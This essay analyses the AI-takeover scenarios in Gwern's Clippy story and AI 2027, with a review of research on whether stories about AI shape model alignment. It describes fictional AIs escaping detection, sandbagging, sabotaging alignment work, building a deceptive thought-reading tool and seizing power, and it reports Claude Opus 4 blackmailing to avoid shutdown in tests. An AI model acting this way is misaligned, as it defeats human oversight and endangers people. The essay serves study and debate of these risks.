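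The alarms that never sound matter more. Software that should notice large data transfers ignores the 50 terabytes that HQU sends out, because the company's researchers consider that a tiny amount. No auditor looks at the long training episode that ends with no reward after a series of near-perfect scores. If the story has a single decisive moment, it is the period when no alarm has sounded and only one copy exists outside the company, running very slowly on a rented machine. A phone call to the machine's owner could have stopped that copy, and an alarm would also have led the company to look at the original run.

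The last chance comes on Monday at a national laboratory that owns LevAIthan, a model about 100 times the size of HQU. Its builders made it safe by dividing it into many parts, each less capable than a person, which exchange messages that people can read and check. This design also makes it slow. Late in the day, LevAIthan concludes that its overseers should push "the big red button" at once. The managers who read this don't have the authority to do so, and they rerun the whole system to rule out a false alarm before telling their superiors. Meanwhile, Clippy sends hijacked drones and bomb threats to the laboratory, and LevAIthan's own safety devices permanently cut its power and connections.

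Gwern never explains what the button does. If it shuts down the internet, the managers could have pressed it on Monday, three days before Thursday's shutdown and before Clippy2 was trained. That training requires the machines to exchange data, so an earlier shutdown might have delayed the ending considerably. It probably wouldn't have prevented the ending, because Thursday's shutdown fails when too many cables, satellites and local networks stay up, and those were there on Monday too.

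Many other people notice part of what is happening. The cryptocurrency's developers find the flaw within a day, which the narrator considers remarkably quick for humans, but Clippy has already moved the money. Security researchers start to analyse the strange new software, then lose their jobs over forged posts. These people find out what they are up against within a week but have no time left to act, whereas the people who resist the Omega Team have years but don't know what they face. Before the escape, a fair number of people could change the outcome, including the reviewer, the researcher and anyone on the company's security staff, though none of them knows it, and after Sunday only Clippy can.

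This Clippy therefore depends on a chain of accidents. It would have been stopped without the lucky improvement, the live internet connection during training or the transfer that nobody notices. But the earlier anomalies, the FluttershAI incident and the European finding all suggest that a similar accident would have followed before long. The accidents explain why the world ends that week, but the catastrophe itself has more to do with companies that train powerful systems on the live internet and don't check their alarms.

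### What the narrator calls Clippy's biggest mistake

Just after its escape, Clippy doesn't know whether anyone has noticed. Hiding would be fatal if someone has, because there is only one copy to find, but otherwise a quiet approach over years or decades would be more likely to succeed than a fast one. Clippy feels sure that it is safe, since it still exists, but it can't be completely certain "and the rewards are enormous", so it chooses speed. The narrator calls this the biggest mistake Clippy will ever make, though one any rational being might have made in its place.

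The size of the reward is a poor reason to choose speed over hiding, because both lead to the same reward. The choice should depend on how likely each is to succeed. Suppose that hiding works 90% of the time if nobody has noticed Clippy and never if somebody has, while speed works 60% of the time if nobody has noticed and 30% if somebody has. Hiding is then the better choice unless the chance of having been noticed is above 50%. These numbers are invented, but Clippy thinks that chance is small, so speed would need a much greater advantage to justify Clippy's decision. Clippy later counts every nanosecond of waiting as lost reward, but a few decades are a small loss to a machine that expects to collect its reward forever.

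The mistake doesn't harm Clippy. It doesn't decide the outcome either, because hiding would have made the takeover more likely, at least by Clippy's own estimate. The choice matters more for people, since a hidden Clippy would have left them years to find it or to build competing AIs. Clippy reasons the same way on the last page, when it is nearly certain that the universe is empty but launches the missiles because it can't be completely sure.

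### Checking the arithmetic

On the second Friday, the narrator compares Clippy's computing power with HQU's. HQU used 4,096 chips for a day, each worth at least eight ordinary devices, or 32,768 device-days in total. Clippy has about a billion devices and uses half of them for research, which gives 3.5 billion device-days over seven days. The ratio is about 107,000, which Gwern rounds to 100,000. Clippy reached a billion devices only on Sunday, so seven days is generous, but five days would still give a ratio of about 76,000.

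LevAIthan was about 100 times larger than HQU, so Clippy has used roughly 1,000 times as much computing as the largest earlier run. The narrator concludes that humanity has spent about 10% of all the computing ever used on the largest AI runs and Clippy the other 90%, but this doesn't follow. He assumes computing spent on the largest runs doubles every 18 months, so each 18-month period uses about as much as all earlier periods combined. With one record run in each period, all the human runs add up to about twice LevAIthan, and Clippy's share is 1,000 parts in 1,002, or 99.8%.

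The narrator also gives a general rule that if something grows k-fold each period, (k − 1)/k of the total belongs to the latest period. That share is 99.9% for k = 1,000 and 90% only for k = 10. The figure could be right if "the largest AI runs" included about 56 runs of record size every 18 months, or three a month, but nothing in the text suggests this. The error understates Clippy's dominance, but the plot doesn't depend on it.

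The plot depends on how much the extra computing improves Clippy's abilities. The narrator borrows a rule from game-playing programs, in which ten times more search adds about 200 points on the Elo scale used to rate chess players. On Sunday Clippy has over 100 times more computing than before, which by this rule adds 400 points and would let it beat its earlier self about 91% of the time. It is an open question whether finding software flaws improves with computing in the same way.

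The devices are also scattered across the world with slow connections between them. A cryptography researcher on LessWrong thought it absurd that HQU could run this way and come within five orders of magnitude of its original performance. A loss that large would cancel almost all of Clippy's gain. Gwern answered that when volunteers trained small models together over the internet, the measured slowdown was around five times. Clippy2 is large, however, so Gwern has Clippy discover a better training method that shortens decades of training to days. This strains his rule about known effects, because no human in the story has found the method.

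### Why this run, and do the papers support it?

Gwern's post on LessWrong drew more than 100 comments. One reader, who had already read many of the cited papers, still couldn't work out how HQU's parts fitted together, and also asked why the disaster hadn't happened earlier. If computers in the story can complete huge numbers of training runs inside an evolutionary search, the reader argued, then slightly simpler models should be nearly as powerful, and one of them should already have taken over the world. Gwern partly answers this by crediting luck and the unusually large batches of data, which were among the settings the reviewer had asked about. That explains why this run beat the researcher's earlier ones, but not why nobody with more money had built such a model first.

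Another commenter called the links a Gish gallop, the debating tactic of making more claims than an opponent can check. Others replied that the links support successive steps of one argument. The most specific dispute was about MuZero, a game-playing program that Gwern cites when HQU learns to search through possible moves inside its own network. A critic pointed out that MuZero's designers had built the search in explicitly. A defender answered that the designers also trained the network to predict the result of the search, so it might have learned to do some searching by itself. The critic replied that the paper contains no evidence that it had. In this case, the citation makes the event conceivable but doesn't show that anyone has observed it.

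The cryptography researcher also objected to the flaw that lets Clippy steal its first money, because it involves a kind of arithmetic that no real system of that type uses. Gwern said he chose it deliberately, since cryptocurrency developers make absurd mistakes all the time. Under the removal test, it hardly matters who is right, because Clippy could have got the money through any other theft.

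A more serious doubt is whether training would make the AI want reward for its own sake and do something completely new to get more. As one reader observed, training strengthens whatever behaviour has earned reward in the past. Without a desire for reward itself, HQU could read about Clippy and carry on with its games.

*It looks like you're trying to take over the narrative* is a line-by-line rebuttal whose author accuses Gwern of imagining a world with a single actor. The author argues that if a general model can find unknown flaws, thousands of specialised models must have found them long before, so thieves have already taken the easy money and defenders have repaired what they could. Commenters replied that general models often beat specialised ones, and that security firms sell many flaws to governments, so nobody repairs them. But one of these commenters conceded that it was "somewhat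 implausible" for a single engineer to train such a model before anyone else, and thought a large company or state project more likely.

The rebuttal's confidence in defenders looks dated after OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems during a test in July 2026. Its point about rivals is harder to dismiss, because Clippy needs a week without them, just as the Omegas needed to have MTurk to themselves. Gwern explains the lack of rivals only by the reporting limit and good luck.

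Some readers thought the story skips the hardest part, what Clippy does in the physical world. One argued that Clippy could perhaps kill everyone but would then have to run mines, refineries, power stations and chip factories with the few robots that already existed. Gwern replied that people kept missing the nuclear war and the engineered plagues in the text, and that some computers need much less electricity than a whole civilisation. His reply accounts for the deaths better than for how the power lines would be repaired afterwards.

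### Do models take on roles from stories about AI?

One commenter found it implausible that an AI would become dangerous by reading about a dangerous AI, but still asked Gwern to keep the story away from programs that collect web pages. Another wrote a mock message urging future models to identify with CelestAI, a fictional AI that satisfies human values through friendship and ponies. Researchers now call this worry self-fulfilling misalignment. A language model first learns to predict enormous amounts of text, a stage called pretraining, and some of that text describes AIs that deceive people or resist being switched off. In later stages, called post-training, developers turn the model into an assistant, which may draw on those descriptions of how AIs behave.

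The closest parallel to HQU's reasoning comes from a 2025 Anthropic experiment summarised in *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026). MacDiarmid and colleagues found that models that learned to cheat on their training tasks (reward hacking) also became misaligned in other ways. Ordinary safety training made them behave well in chats but not when they carried out tasks as agents. The wider misbehaviour disappeared when the researchers gave the models documents that broke the association between such cheating and being bad. So the models' behaviour depended partly on how they interpreted their own cheating, and HQU reasons in roughly the same way when it treats its interest in hacking as evidence that it is Clippy.

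Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested the influence of text directly by training language models from scratch and varying only the training text about AI. They trained one model on ordinary web text and another on the same text with most discussion of AI removed. For two more, they added about 1% of artificial documents to the ordinary text, in which AIs behaved badly for one model and well for the other. These documents included news articles and research papers as well as science fiction and film plots. The team then had the models choose between a good and a bad action in thousands of short scenarios. They based one scenario on the passage in *AI 2027* in which an AI has to decide whose goals its successor will serve.

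The model trained on ordinary text chose the bad action 45% of the time. The figure was 31% without the discussion of AI, 51% with extra bad examples, and 9% with extra good examples. Random guessing would give 50%, so the rise from 45% to 51% is weak evidence that bad examples corrupt a model. The rise also did not appear on a second set of questions, for which the team had written no documents. On those questions, the good examples still cut the figure from 40% to 6%. After post-training, the model with extra bad examples behaved better than the one with ordinary text. The models were small, and the team had the resources to train each version only once.

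Larger models seem to respond less. In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* described a similar experiment on a model comparable to o4-mini, one of the company's 2025 reasoning models. The researchers used 230,000 of the same documents for each version, then trained the models to reason about mathematics and code, without any safety training. The documents still had the expected effect on the original questions, but it was smaller. The difference mostly vanished in tests that resembled real chats or agent work, and on one test the model trained on documents about bad AIs behaved better. OpenAI's researchers have no good explanation for this, but suggest that training on descriptions of misbehaviour might help a model learn more quickly what to avoid.

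Anthropic thinks the influence on its own models was considerable. In a fictional test, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down in up to 96% of runs. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* traces this behaviour mainly to pretraining, and says later safety training failed to correct it. Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026) quotes the company's researchers as saying the model most likely learned such behaviour from science fiction. Anthropic then trained a model on documents about the principles it wants Claude to follow, together with stories about admirable AIs, and the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. This shows that good stories and principles together can help, but not that bad stories caused the problem, or how much of the improvement came from the good ones.

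The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, considers pretraining "a minority influence" on a model's alignment and thinks post-training matters much more. The OpenAI results fit this view better than Anthropic's do. None of these experiments produced anything close to what happens to HQU, which changes its idea of itself after one web page. Tice and colleagues used an average of about 2,800 documents for each scenario, and the bad ones had only a slight effect.

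The page may not be essential to Gwern's plot. HQU had learned in its first hour that taking control of its surroundings is a good way to solve most problems, and it imagines Clippy's final victory while reading a different text, a review of a game about paperclips. One LessWrong commenter proposed filling the internet with plausible stories about friendly AIs, so that a model like HQU would recognise itself in them. Another replied that HQU cares only about reward, and that friendly AIs don't promise as much of it. In real models, adding good examples reduced bad choices far more than removing discussion of AI did, so the proposal has worked better than that reply suggests. Some of the training data in Tice and colleagues' later experiments came from a group called Hyperstition, which had collected hundreds of thousands of stories about well-behaved AIs.

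## Who makes the decisions in AI 2027 before its endings split?

The Omegas and Clippy both succeed largely because outsiders don't understand what is happening until it is too late. In *AI 2027*, the White House and China's leaders know a good deal about the leading AI project at least eight months before the endings split. The shared part of the story runs from mid-2025 to October 2027, when a committee meets to decide whether the company OpenBrain should stop using its newest AI, Agent-4.

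### How the team wrote it

Lifland wrote the first draft in early 2024 with some help from Kokotajlo, he recalled in episode *50* of AXRP, an AI safety research podcast (2026). Larsen joined about six months later, and Dean worked part-time on computing power and security. The team worked forward one period at a time without aiming at a particular ending, and wrote the AI takeover ending first.

Lifland noticed that this method leaves out unlikely events. If some extraordinary event has a 3% chance of happening each month, a writer who always picks the most likely next step will never include it. But over the 28 months from mid-2025 to October 2027, the chance of at least one such event is about 57%. The team tried to allow for this, though Lifland thinks they probably still included too few surprises.

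The tabletop exercises also influenced the text. According to the AI Futures Project's *About Us* page, an exercise takes four hours and needs 8 to 14 players. Steven Adler's *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk* describes a session in which one person played the US President, another represented the whole AI safety community, and Adler played the AI. Each half-hour round covered a few months. Adler rolled dice to find out his character's values, and learned that it would put its own survival ahead of humanity's good.

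Most exercises end with superintelligence, but otherwise the results vary. In some, the governments leave everything to the leading company, and a few end in a world war. This suggests that people's choices can matter, although the dice account for some of the variation. An exercise has to give every player something to do, so it probably exaggerates how many would have real influence. All the exercises start in April 2027, after China has stolen the company's AI, because the team considers later events much harder to predict. They therefore can't show whether the theft was likely or what would have happened without it.

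The research supplements influenced the plot less than their position beside it suggests. Lifland told AXRP that the computing power estimates went more or less straight into the story. The forecasts of how soon AI would reach each level, however, mainly explained the team's reasoning, and changing the story's dates to match a new forecast would have taken too much work.

### From Agent-1 to Agent-4

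OpenBrain trains its AIs to be especially good at AI research, and each one helps build the next. The capability jump therefore happens in a series of steps, which readers can compare using the AI R&D progress multiplier.

| Date | AI | Multiplier | What it can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Agent-1 | 1.5 | Solves well-defined coding problems but does badly at long tasks |
| January 2027 | Agent-2 | 3 | Runs experiments almost as well as the best human engineers |
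| March 2027 | Agent-3 | 4 | Superhuman coder |
| June 2027 | Agent-3, improved | 10 | Does most of the research, and few human staff can still contribute |
| August 2027 | OpenBrain's best AI | 25 | Superhuman AI researcher |
| September 2027 | Agent-4 | about 50 | Each copy is better at AI research than any human |

*Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) defines the two milestones. A company has a superhuman coder when it can use 5% of its computing power to run 30 times as many AI agents as it has human researchers, with each agent completing coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best coder. A superhuman AI researcher meets the same standard for all the mental work of AI research, including choosing which experiments to run. The scenario's list of milestones dates the superhuman AI researcher to August, but the story introduces Agent-4 as that researcher in September.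 Two more milestones, the second of which is superintelligence, come after the committee's vote.

In AI 2027, a superhuman coder speeds up research by only a factor of four, because researchers still have to wait for experiments to finish and decide what to try next. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate that it makes the coding itself about 100 times faster. OpenBrain's 200,000 copies of Agent-3 do as much coding as 50,000 of the best human coders working at 30 times normal speed, but most of that extra labour is wasted on waiting.

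Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate the time between milestones by asking how long each step would take people without AI help, then dividing by the multiplier. Their median for the step from coder to researcher is four years, setting aside a 15% chance that the first superhuman coder can already do the rest of a researcher's work. Four years of human work would take almost ten months at a multiplier of 5, their figure for a superhuman coder, and about two months at 25. In the story, the step takes five months, which is reasonable if the multiplier rises from 5 to 25 along the way. But the four years are largely a guess, and Lifland told AXRP that it is hard even to know how to ask people for such an estimate.

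The later steps are much larger than the earlier ones. If each multiplier in the table holds until the next one replaces it, OpenBrain does 113 months' worth of ordinary algorithmic research between January and the end of September 2027. No single day accounts for the jump, but August and September, the two months before the committee meets, account for 75 of the 113, or about two-thirds. The early steps may be too large. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) forecasts a smaller AI speedup to research before AI fully automates coding, and puts that milestone three to five years later than the team's earlier model did.

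The AIs' goals also change gradually. Agent-2 is mostly aligned, apart from a tendency to flatter. Agent-3 tries to do what looks good to OpenBrain, even when it isn't good. Agent-4's goals differ from OpenBrain's, and it knowingly works against the company. All three are trained mostly by rewarding success at difficult tasks, and the training often rewards answers that only seem honest as much as honest ones.

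### Choices in Beijing, Washington and San Francisco

In mid-2026, China has about 12% of the world's computing power for AI, and its best AI company, DeepCent, is roughly six months behind OpenBrain. The General Secretary, who has long distrusted software companies, decides to nationalise AI research. Companies begin to share their discoveries, and most new chips go to a huge, heavily guarded site beside a nuclear power plant. China's spies also prepare to steal the weights of an OpenBrain AI. Weights are the numbers produced by training, and anyone who has them and enough computers can run the AI. The spies expect only one chance, so the leadership has to choose between stealing Agent-1 now and waiting for a better AI.

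OpenBrain's executives make the next important choice in January 2027, when they decide not to release Agent-2. The company cites its safety team's finding that Agent-2 could probably survive and copy itself if it escaped, but it also wants to use Agent-2 for its own research. Only about 250 people officially know what Agent-2 can do, 200 at OpenBrain and 50 in government, and just ten of them work on alignment.

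The President learns about Agent-2 in February and considers nationalising OpenBrain. Advisers from the technology industry argue against it, so he only adds security requirements to the company's defence contract. Soon afterwards, the Chinese leadership orders the theft of Agent-2. The theft succeeds, and the President retaliates with cyberattacks on DeepCent. They do little damage because China has already moved much of its computing to a guarded site and cut it off from outside networks.

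In March, OpenBrain lets its AIs stop reasoning in English. Agent-3 thinks in "neuralese", long lists of numbers that carry over 1,000 times more information than words but people can't read. Nobody in the plot treats this as a major decision, but in *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, Scott Alexander hopes that real researchers who face it will ask, "isn't this the decision that doomed humanity in that AI 2027 thing?" *AI 2027* is less definite that it does, because AIs might also learn to hide messages in ordinary English, and in one ending the company goes back to reasoning that people can read.

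Agent-4 chooses not to escape, though escape was essential to Clippy and the obvious move for Prometheus. Lifland explained on the AXRP podcast that an escaped AI would have far fewer computers than the company's other AIs and might be caught. If Agent-4 stays, OpenBrain will ask it to design its successor, and in time the company and the government may depend on it for advice. So it quietly sabotages some of the alignment research and plans to make the next AI loyal to itself.

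Agent-3, which is assigned to test Agent-4, finds that Agent-4 does better at some alignment tasks when random noise disturbs its thinking, as if it had been trying to do badly. Other tools show that it often thinks about deception and takeover. The alignment researchers describe the evidence in a memo and ask OpenBrain to stop using Agent-4. The company's leaders hesitate because the evidence is inconclusive and DeepCent is only two months behind. In October, a whistleblower gives the memo to the New York Times. Congress issues subpoenas, foreign leaders demand a pause, and the White House sets up an Oversight Committee of officials and company leaders. The White House also considers replacing OpenBrain's CEO but backs down after the staff protest.

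### Three choices under the removal test

Without the theft, DeepCent would probably have fallen further behind. It has half as much computing power as OpenBrain, and its own AIs would have helped its researchers less than the stolen Agent-2 does. Opponents of a pause in September and October rely heavily on the argument that DeepCent is only two months behind. If DeepCent had been a year behind, OpenBrain could have paused for several months and kept its lead, so the committee would have had a much easier decision.

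But another theft could easily have taken its place. Chinese spies have been inside OpenBrain for years, and the company greatly improves its security only after the weights are stolen. Kokotajlo thinks real companies are similarly exposed. The interview *Daniel Kokotajlo on AI 2027* reports that security experts at major AI labs assume China could take what it really wanted. The removal test therefore has to remove every successful theft, which would require OpenBrain to be much more secure from 2026 onwards. Even then, Agent-4 would probably have been misaligned, because its goals come from OpenBrain's training methods and the company was already rushing before the theft. The theft mainly affects how large a sacrifice a pause would seem to be.

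The President's refusal to nationalise OpenBrain matters less. A state-owned OpenBrain would have had the same researchers, training methods and Chinese rival. It might have had better security, but probably not in time to stop the theft, since even the President's smaller measures come too late. By October the government shares control of the company anyway. Nationalisation could have mattered more for who holds power if the AI does what people want, because officials would have been in charge from the start.

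The leak is the most interesting of the three because its importance depends on the ending. Without it, the memo would stay inside OpenBrain, whose leaders have already read it and carried on. The White House, already nervous, might still hear about it from the officials with access, but would have less reason to act quickly. OpenBrain is doing about a year's research every week, so even a short delay could give Agent-4 time to build its successor. The takeover could therefore happen without the leak, but the ending in which OpenBrain slows down probably depends on it. That ending also depends on the steps before the leak: Agent-3's tests, the researchers who see a pattern in the results, and the memo.

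These steps could easily have failed. According to a footnote in *AI 2027*, it is "very plausible" that nobody would have caught Agent-4, which is already somewhat better than people at the relevant work. In May, four months earlier, the government's security checks had pushed out staff sympathetic to AI safety over fears that they would become whistleblowers. Lucky accidents produce the catastrophe in Gwern's story, whereas in *AI 2027* a chain of lucky events gives people a chance to prevent a takeover that would happen if they went on as before.

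### How the cast shrinks

OpenBrain believes only the executive branch can stop it. Congress and the courts are too slow, too divided or deferential, and too poorly informed. Britain has an agreement to examine OpenBrain's models before deployment, but the company decides that this covers only public releases, so Britain learns nothing about Agent-3 in the spring. The European Union is in a similar position. In August, the United States' closest allies get limited access to a few copies, mainly because the United States may need their goodwill in a conflict.

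The other American companies, slow to react, release AIs in July that are almost as good as the one OpenBrain had in January. They realise they can't compete and call for immediate regulation, but by then the President supports OpenBrain. The White House draws up a plan to give OpenBrain its rivals' data centres by seizing them, which would raise its share of the world's AI computing from 20% to 50%. Freely available models don't constrain OpenBrain either. Alexander expects them to stay a year or two behind the leaders, about as long as the intelligence explosion takes.

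China keeps its influence because AI 2027 combines all its AI companies into one project. But it approaches American diplomats about an arms control treaty without success, and by August it has just 10% of the world's computing power. It can slow OpenBrain down only by attacking data centres or Taiwan, where most of the chips come from. Some Chinese officials want to act against Taiwan, but nobody does before the vote.

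Readers have objected most to the scenario's single leading American company. The LessWrong post *thoughts on ai 2027* argues that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic are close together, and that ideas spread as researchers change jobs. It therefore calls a front-runner three or more months ahead "very wrong", especially in a story that depends so much on racing. Lifland told AXRP that OpenAI had seemed to be ahead when he started. The gap had narrowed by publication, but changing the story to reflect this would have affected the whole plot. He now thinks the team could have foreseen a close race, since OpenAI had led mostly by using more computing power, and its rivals were able to catch up.

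If OpenBrain had faced close rivals, it could not have kept its best AI months ahead of anything the public had seen, and several companies could have checked one another's power. But they would have had to worry about each other as well as China, so a pause might have been harder to agree on. Lifland points out that a government could still help a favoured company crush the rest. More companies would therefore mean more actors with real power only while the government stayed neutral.

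### Many characters, about five actors

Before the vote, five actors could arguably have changed the ending. OpenBrain's leaders could have published Agent-2's abilities, kept its successors' reasoning readable or stopped using Agent-4 in September. The President could have ordered them to do any of these things. China's leaders could have decided against the theft. The alignment team and the whistleblower, counted here as one actor, could have kept quiet. Agent-4 could have tried to escape or avoided leaving evidence. OpenBrain's other employees might be a sixth, since their protest saves the CEO's job, but the text doesn't suggest that a new CEO would have decided differently.

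AI 2027 has more decision-makers than Tegmark's prelude, which has one, and they understand their situation better than most of the people who might have stopped Clippy. But they aren't equally free. The race gives the President and OpenBrain's leaders a reason to continue each time they might stop, and China's leaders have good reason to steal when they are losing. OpenBrain's leaders have the most opportunities to choose differently, and in September, before the leak, they could have paused without anybody's permission. In *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, Alexander similarly argues that if things move this fast, safety will depend on a company's leaders, its alignment team and its ordinary staff, because there will be no time for new laws or a public campaign. He suggests that companies publish their arguments for why an AI is safe, so that hundreds of people could check them instead of tens.

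Agent-4 is the least convincing of the five. It runs OpenBrain's cybersecurity, so it could presumably have read the memo and the discussions about switching it off. Yet the text describes no response from it between its exposure and the committee meeting. Perhaps it judges that any reaction would confirm the suspicions, or perhaps it is better at research than at influencing people within the company. If it had acted, it might have discredited the researchers, as Clippy does, and the committee might never have met.

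Many of the other characters have too little time to influence events. AI 2027 says AI could plausibly improve up to five times more slowly than it does in the scenario. At that slowest pace, the seven months between the superhuman coder and the committee would last almost three years. In that time, Congress could pass a law, the allies could insist on seeing Agent-3, and the trailing companies could campaign for regulation before the President had committed to OpenBrain.

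## How much does the committee vote in AI 2027 decide?

In October 2027, the Oversight Committee must decide whether OpenBrain may keep using Agent-4. In one ending of *AI 2027*, the committee votes 6–4 to continue, and AIs kill everyone in 2030. In the other, two members vote differently, making it 6–4 to slow down, and humanity survives.

It isn't clear why two members would vote differently in the two endings. In the slowdown ending they respond to public pressure and their own fears of misalignment, but they face the same pressure and evidence in the race ending. OpenBrain's CEO, who pretends to be neutral, has proposed a compromise in which Agent-4 gets more safety training and closer monitoring while research continues at almost full speed. A member can therefore vote to continue without dismissing the danger, if they believe these measures will deal with it.

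The removal test gives different results for the two votes. If the committee never met, OpenBrain would presumably go on using Agent-4, as it did in September after its leaders had heard the evidence, and the race ending would follow. The slowdown ending can't happen unless somebody orders a slowdown. AI 2027 doesn't say what happens in a tie, but if a tie leaves things as they are, any one of the six members who vote to slow down could have brought back the race by switching sides. No single member of the majority in the race ending could have stopped it that way.

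The authors don't think the two choices were equally likely, though the matching vote scores make it look that way. They wrote the race ending first because it seemed the most plausible continuation. For the slowdown ending, they went back to the same point and asked what would most likely leave people in control. This took several attempts because they were steering towards a good outcome from a bad position. Lifland told AXRP that the team wanted to see what success would require. They also worried that a single ending would make them seem more certain of disaster than they were.

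### The race ending

After the vote to continue, OpenBrain changes its written principles for the AI (the "Spec") and retrains Agent-4 a little, and the warning signs go away. Agent-4 is still misaligned and is now more careful. Like its makers, it has to work out how to build an AI that shares its goals. OpenBrain has ten alignment researchers, helped by many copies of Agent-3 whose judgment they can't trust, while Agent-4 has 300,000 copies of itself thinking at 60 times human speed. Agent-4 doesn't know which of its many conflicting drives are its real goals, so it gives its successor, Agent-5, the single goal of making the world safe for Agent-4.

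OpenBrain starts using Agent-5 in November 2027. Older AIs are supposed to watch it, but Agent-4 is on its side. Agent-2 does most of the monitoring, according to a footnote in *AI 2027*, because Agent-3 and Agent-4 cost more to run than Agent-5 and the company sees little sense in paying more for a less intelligent AI. Agent-5 also builds a tool that appears to read an AI's thoughts. The tool is accurate in every test, but then falsely shows that Agent-5's own thoughts are harmless.

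People get another chance to pause that month, when China's General Secretary offers unprecedented concessions in return for one. He is losing the race, and his own safety researchers have frightened him with their case that the AIs are misaligned. Most Americans favour talks, but OpenBrain's leaders ask the President why they should stop while they are winning, and he agrees with them. This choice is also decisive, because a pause might still have kept Agent-5 out of the government. However, the President would have found a pause harder to justify than in October, since much of the evidence reaching the committee now comes from Agent-5.

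By December, cabinet members, military leaders and the most powerful members of Congress can consult Agent-5, and almost everyone with access talks to it for hours a day. AI 2027 calls December "probably the last month in which humans had any plausible chance" of controlling their future.

In 2028 Agent-5 persuades the American military that China is building terrifying new weapons, while China's AIs persuade Beijing of the same about America. Both governments set up special economic zones where AIs direct factory construction with little regulation, and by the end of the year the zones produce a million robots a month. The Chinese AI, DeepCent-2, recognises what Agent-5 is doing because it would do the same. The two AIs have different goals, but neither wants war. In 2029 they propose a peace treaty under which both countries will replace their AIs with a jointly designed successor, Consensus-1,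 which publicly aims to help America and China flourish but actually serves the two AIs that designed it.

Consensus-1 fills the zones, large parts of the ocean and then the land around people's homes with factories and solar panels. In mid-2030 it decides that people are too much in the way. It releases a dozen biological weapons in major cities, lets them spread unnoticed to almost everyone, and sets them off with a chemical spray. Drones kill the survivors.

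### Why the strike comes two and a half years late

Agent-5 could plausibly attempt a coup in December 2027, but people could probably still switch it off if they tried. They also have nuclear weapons and run nearly all the world's industry. Agent-5 depends on that industry for electricity and new chips, so killing people now would leave it without either. It first needs robots that can build and repair everything, including more robots. Research can speed up a hundredfold inside a data centre, but building factories takes longer, so the robot economy needs 2028 and 2029 to grow.

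Agent-5 also loses very little by waiting. It wants resources from space, and starting a few years later would reduce what it can eventually reach by only a tiny fraction. If that fraction were a millionth, waiting would be worthwhile as long as it raised the chance of success by more than about one in a million. Gwern's Clippy was in a similar position just after its escape and chose to act quickly. Agent-5 makes the more sensible choice to wait, which gives people two prosperous years.

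Lifland told AXRP that the team had no strong view about the length of the delay and hadn't thought much about its exact timing. He acknowledged that it might be slightly odd for the AI to be sure that people won't take back control but not yet sure that it can do without them. The two beliefs are compatible, however, because the first is about what officials will decide, which Agent-5 can influence every day, while the second is about whether a new kind of economy will keep running once no people are left to help.

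People lose control in two stages. In December 2027 they can still stop Agent-5 but are losing the desire to. By late 2029 everyone knows that the AIs would win a fight. If the point of no return comes in the first stage, as the authors and Lifland think, its date depends on how well Agent-5 can keep officials on its side.

Agent-5 lobbies, trades favours and gives excellent advice, but AI 2027 deliberately doesn't give it the power to talk anyone into anything. AI 2027 suggests that the story would work even if Agent-5 were only as persuasive as a typical corporate lobbyist. That is believable for the first few months, when the President and the committee already want to continue, but harder to believe for all of 2028, when one well-documented leak might have turned the military against an AI that was still replaceable. A reader who gives Agent-5 ordinary political skills could reasonably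 move the point of no return to the second half of 2028.

A vote to continue leads more surely to the loss of control than to extinction, because the AIs could take over just as completely without killing everyone. Lifland puts the chance that a misaligned AI would kill everyone below 50%, and says many of his co-authors were close to 50% when they wrote the scenario. Keeping people alive somewhere would slow the AIs' expansion only slightly, and an AI that cared about people even a tiny amount might accept the delay.

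### What has to go right after a vote to slow down

In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, Agent-4 keeps running after the committee votes to slow down. OpenBrain first closes the shared memory that half a million copies of Agent-4 use to exchange thoughts, so they have to write to each other in English. The company also brings in several dozen outside researchers, which gives it five times as much alignment expertise. The researchers take saved versions of Agent-4 from different weeks, isolate them, and ask each one the same questions about its earlier research. Every version claims that the work is too complicated for humans. But the researchers know the field and keep asking about details, and the versions contradict each other because they can't agree on a story.

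The researchers work out that Agent-4 has largely learned how to interpret the inner workings of neural networks, and that it kept this secret so that it could make the next AI loyal to itself. OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down only after this discovery. The discovery depends on Agent-4, a superhuman AI, failing to prepare for an interrogation that it had some reason to expect.

OpenBrain's next model, Safer-1, reasons in English. The researchers avoid rewarding it for thoughts that look good, since that could teach it to hide the bad ones. Safer-1 speeds up research by a factor of 20, compared with 70 for Agent-4, and it is still misaligned because its training is largely the same as Agent-4's. But people can read its thoughts, so they would soon notice a plot. According to a footnote, OpenBrain uses Agent-4's help to train Safer-1, although in the main text it has already shut Agent-4 down.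 If the footnote is right, people rely partly on Agent-4's work to escape from it.

Researchers learn from Safer-1's faults by trying many ways of training it and reading its thoughts to see which of the intended principles it has adopted. By January 2028 they have a method that instils the right goals, not just the appearance of them, and they use it to train Safer-2. Safer-2 helps develop and check Safer-3, whose thoughts people can no longer read directly, and Safer-3 designs Safer-4. If the method had only taught Safer-2 to think acceptable thoughts, each later AI might have inherited the problem.

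Safer-4, which arrives in April 2028, is a superintelligence. AIs wrote most of the evidence that it is safe, and the alignment team knows that any mistake would be discovered too late. Some of the team beg for more time, but DeepCent is close behind and OpenBrain carries on. Superintelligence arrives in December 2027 in the race ending, so the slowdown delays it by four months.

Even this short delay erases OpenBrain's lead over China. To win it back, the President carries out the plan made in August and has five trailing American companies sell most of their computers to OpenBrain. Their leaders agree in return for a place in the merged project. OpenBrain now has five times as much computing power as DeepCent and slowly pulls ahead. If the companies had fought the plan in court, OpenBrain would have had only twice as much, and the committee might have come under pressure to abandon the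 safer models.

The merger puts a small group of executives and officials in charge of AIs that may soon obey any order. A few of them fantasise about hiding instructions in the Spec that would make every later AI loyal to them. Nobody does it, because some have scruples and others fear that their allies or the AIs would betray them. Such loyalty would also be harder to hide because the AIs' thoughts are readable. The members then agree that the full committee must approve changes to the Spec, and that every member may read the others' conversations with the AIs.

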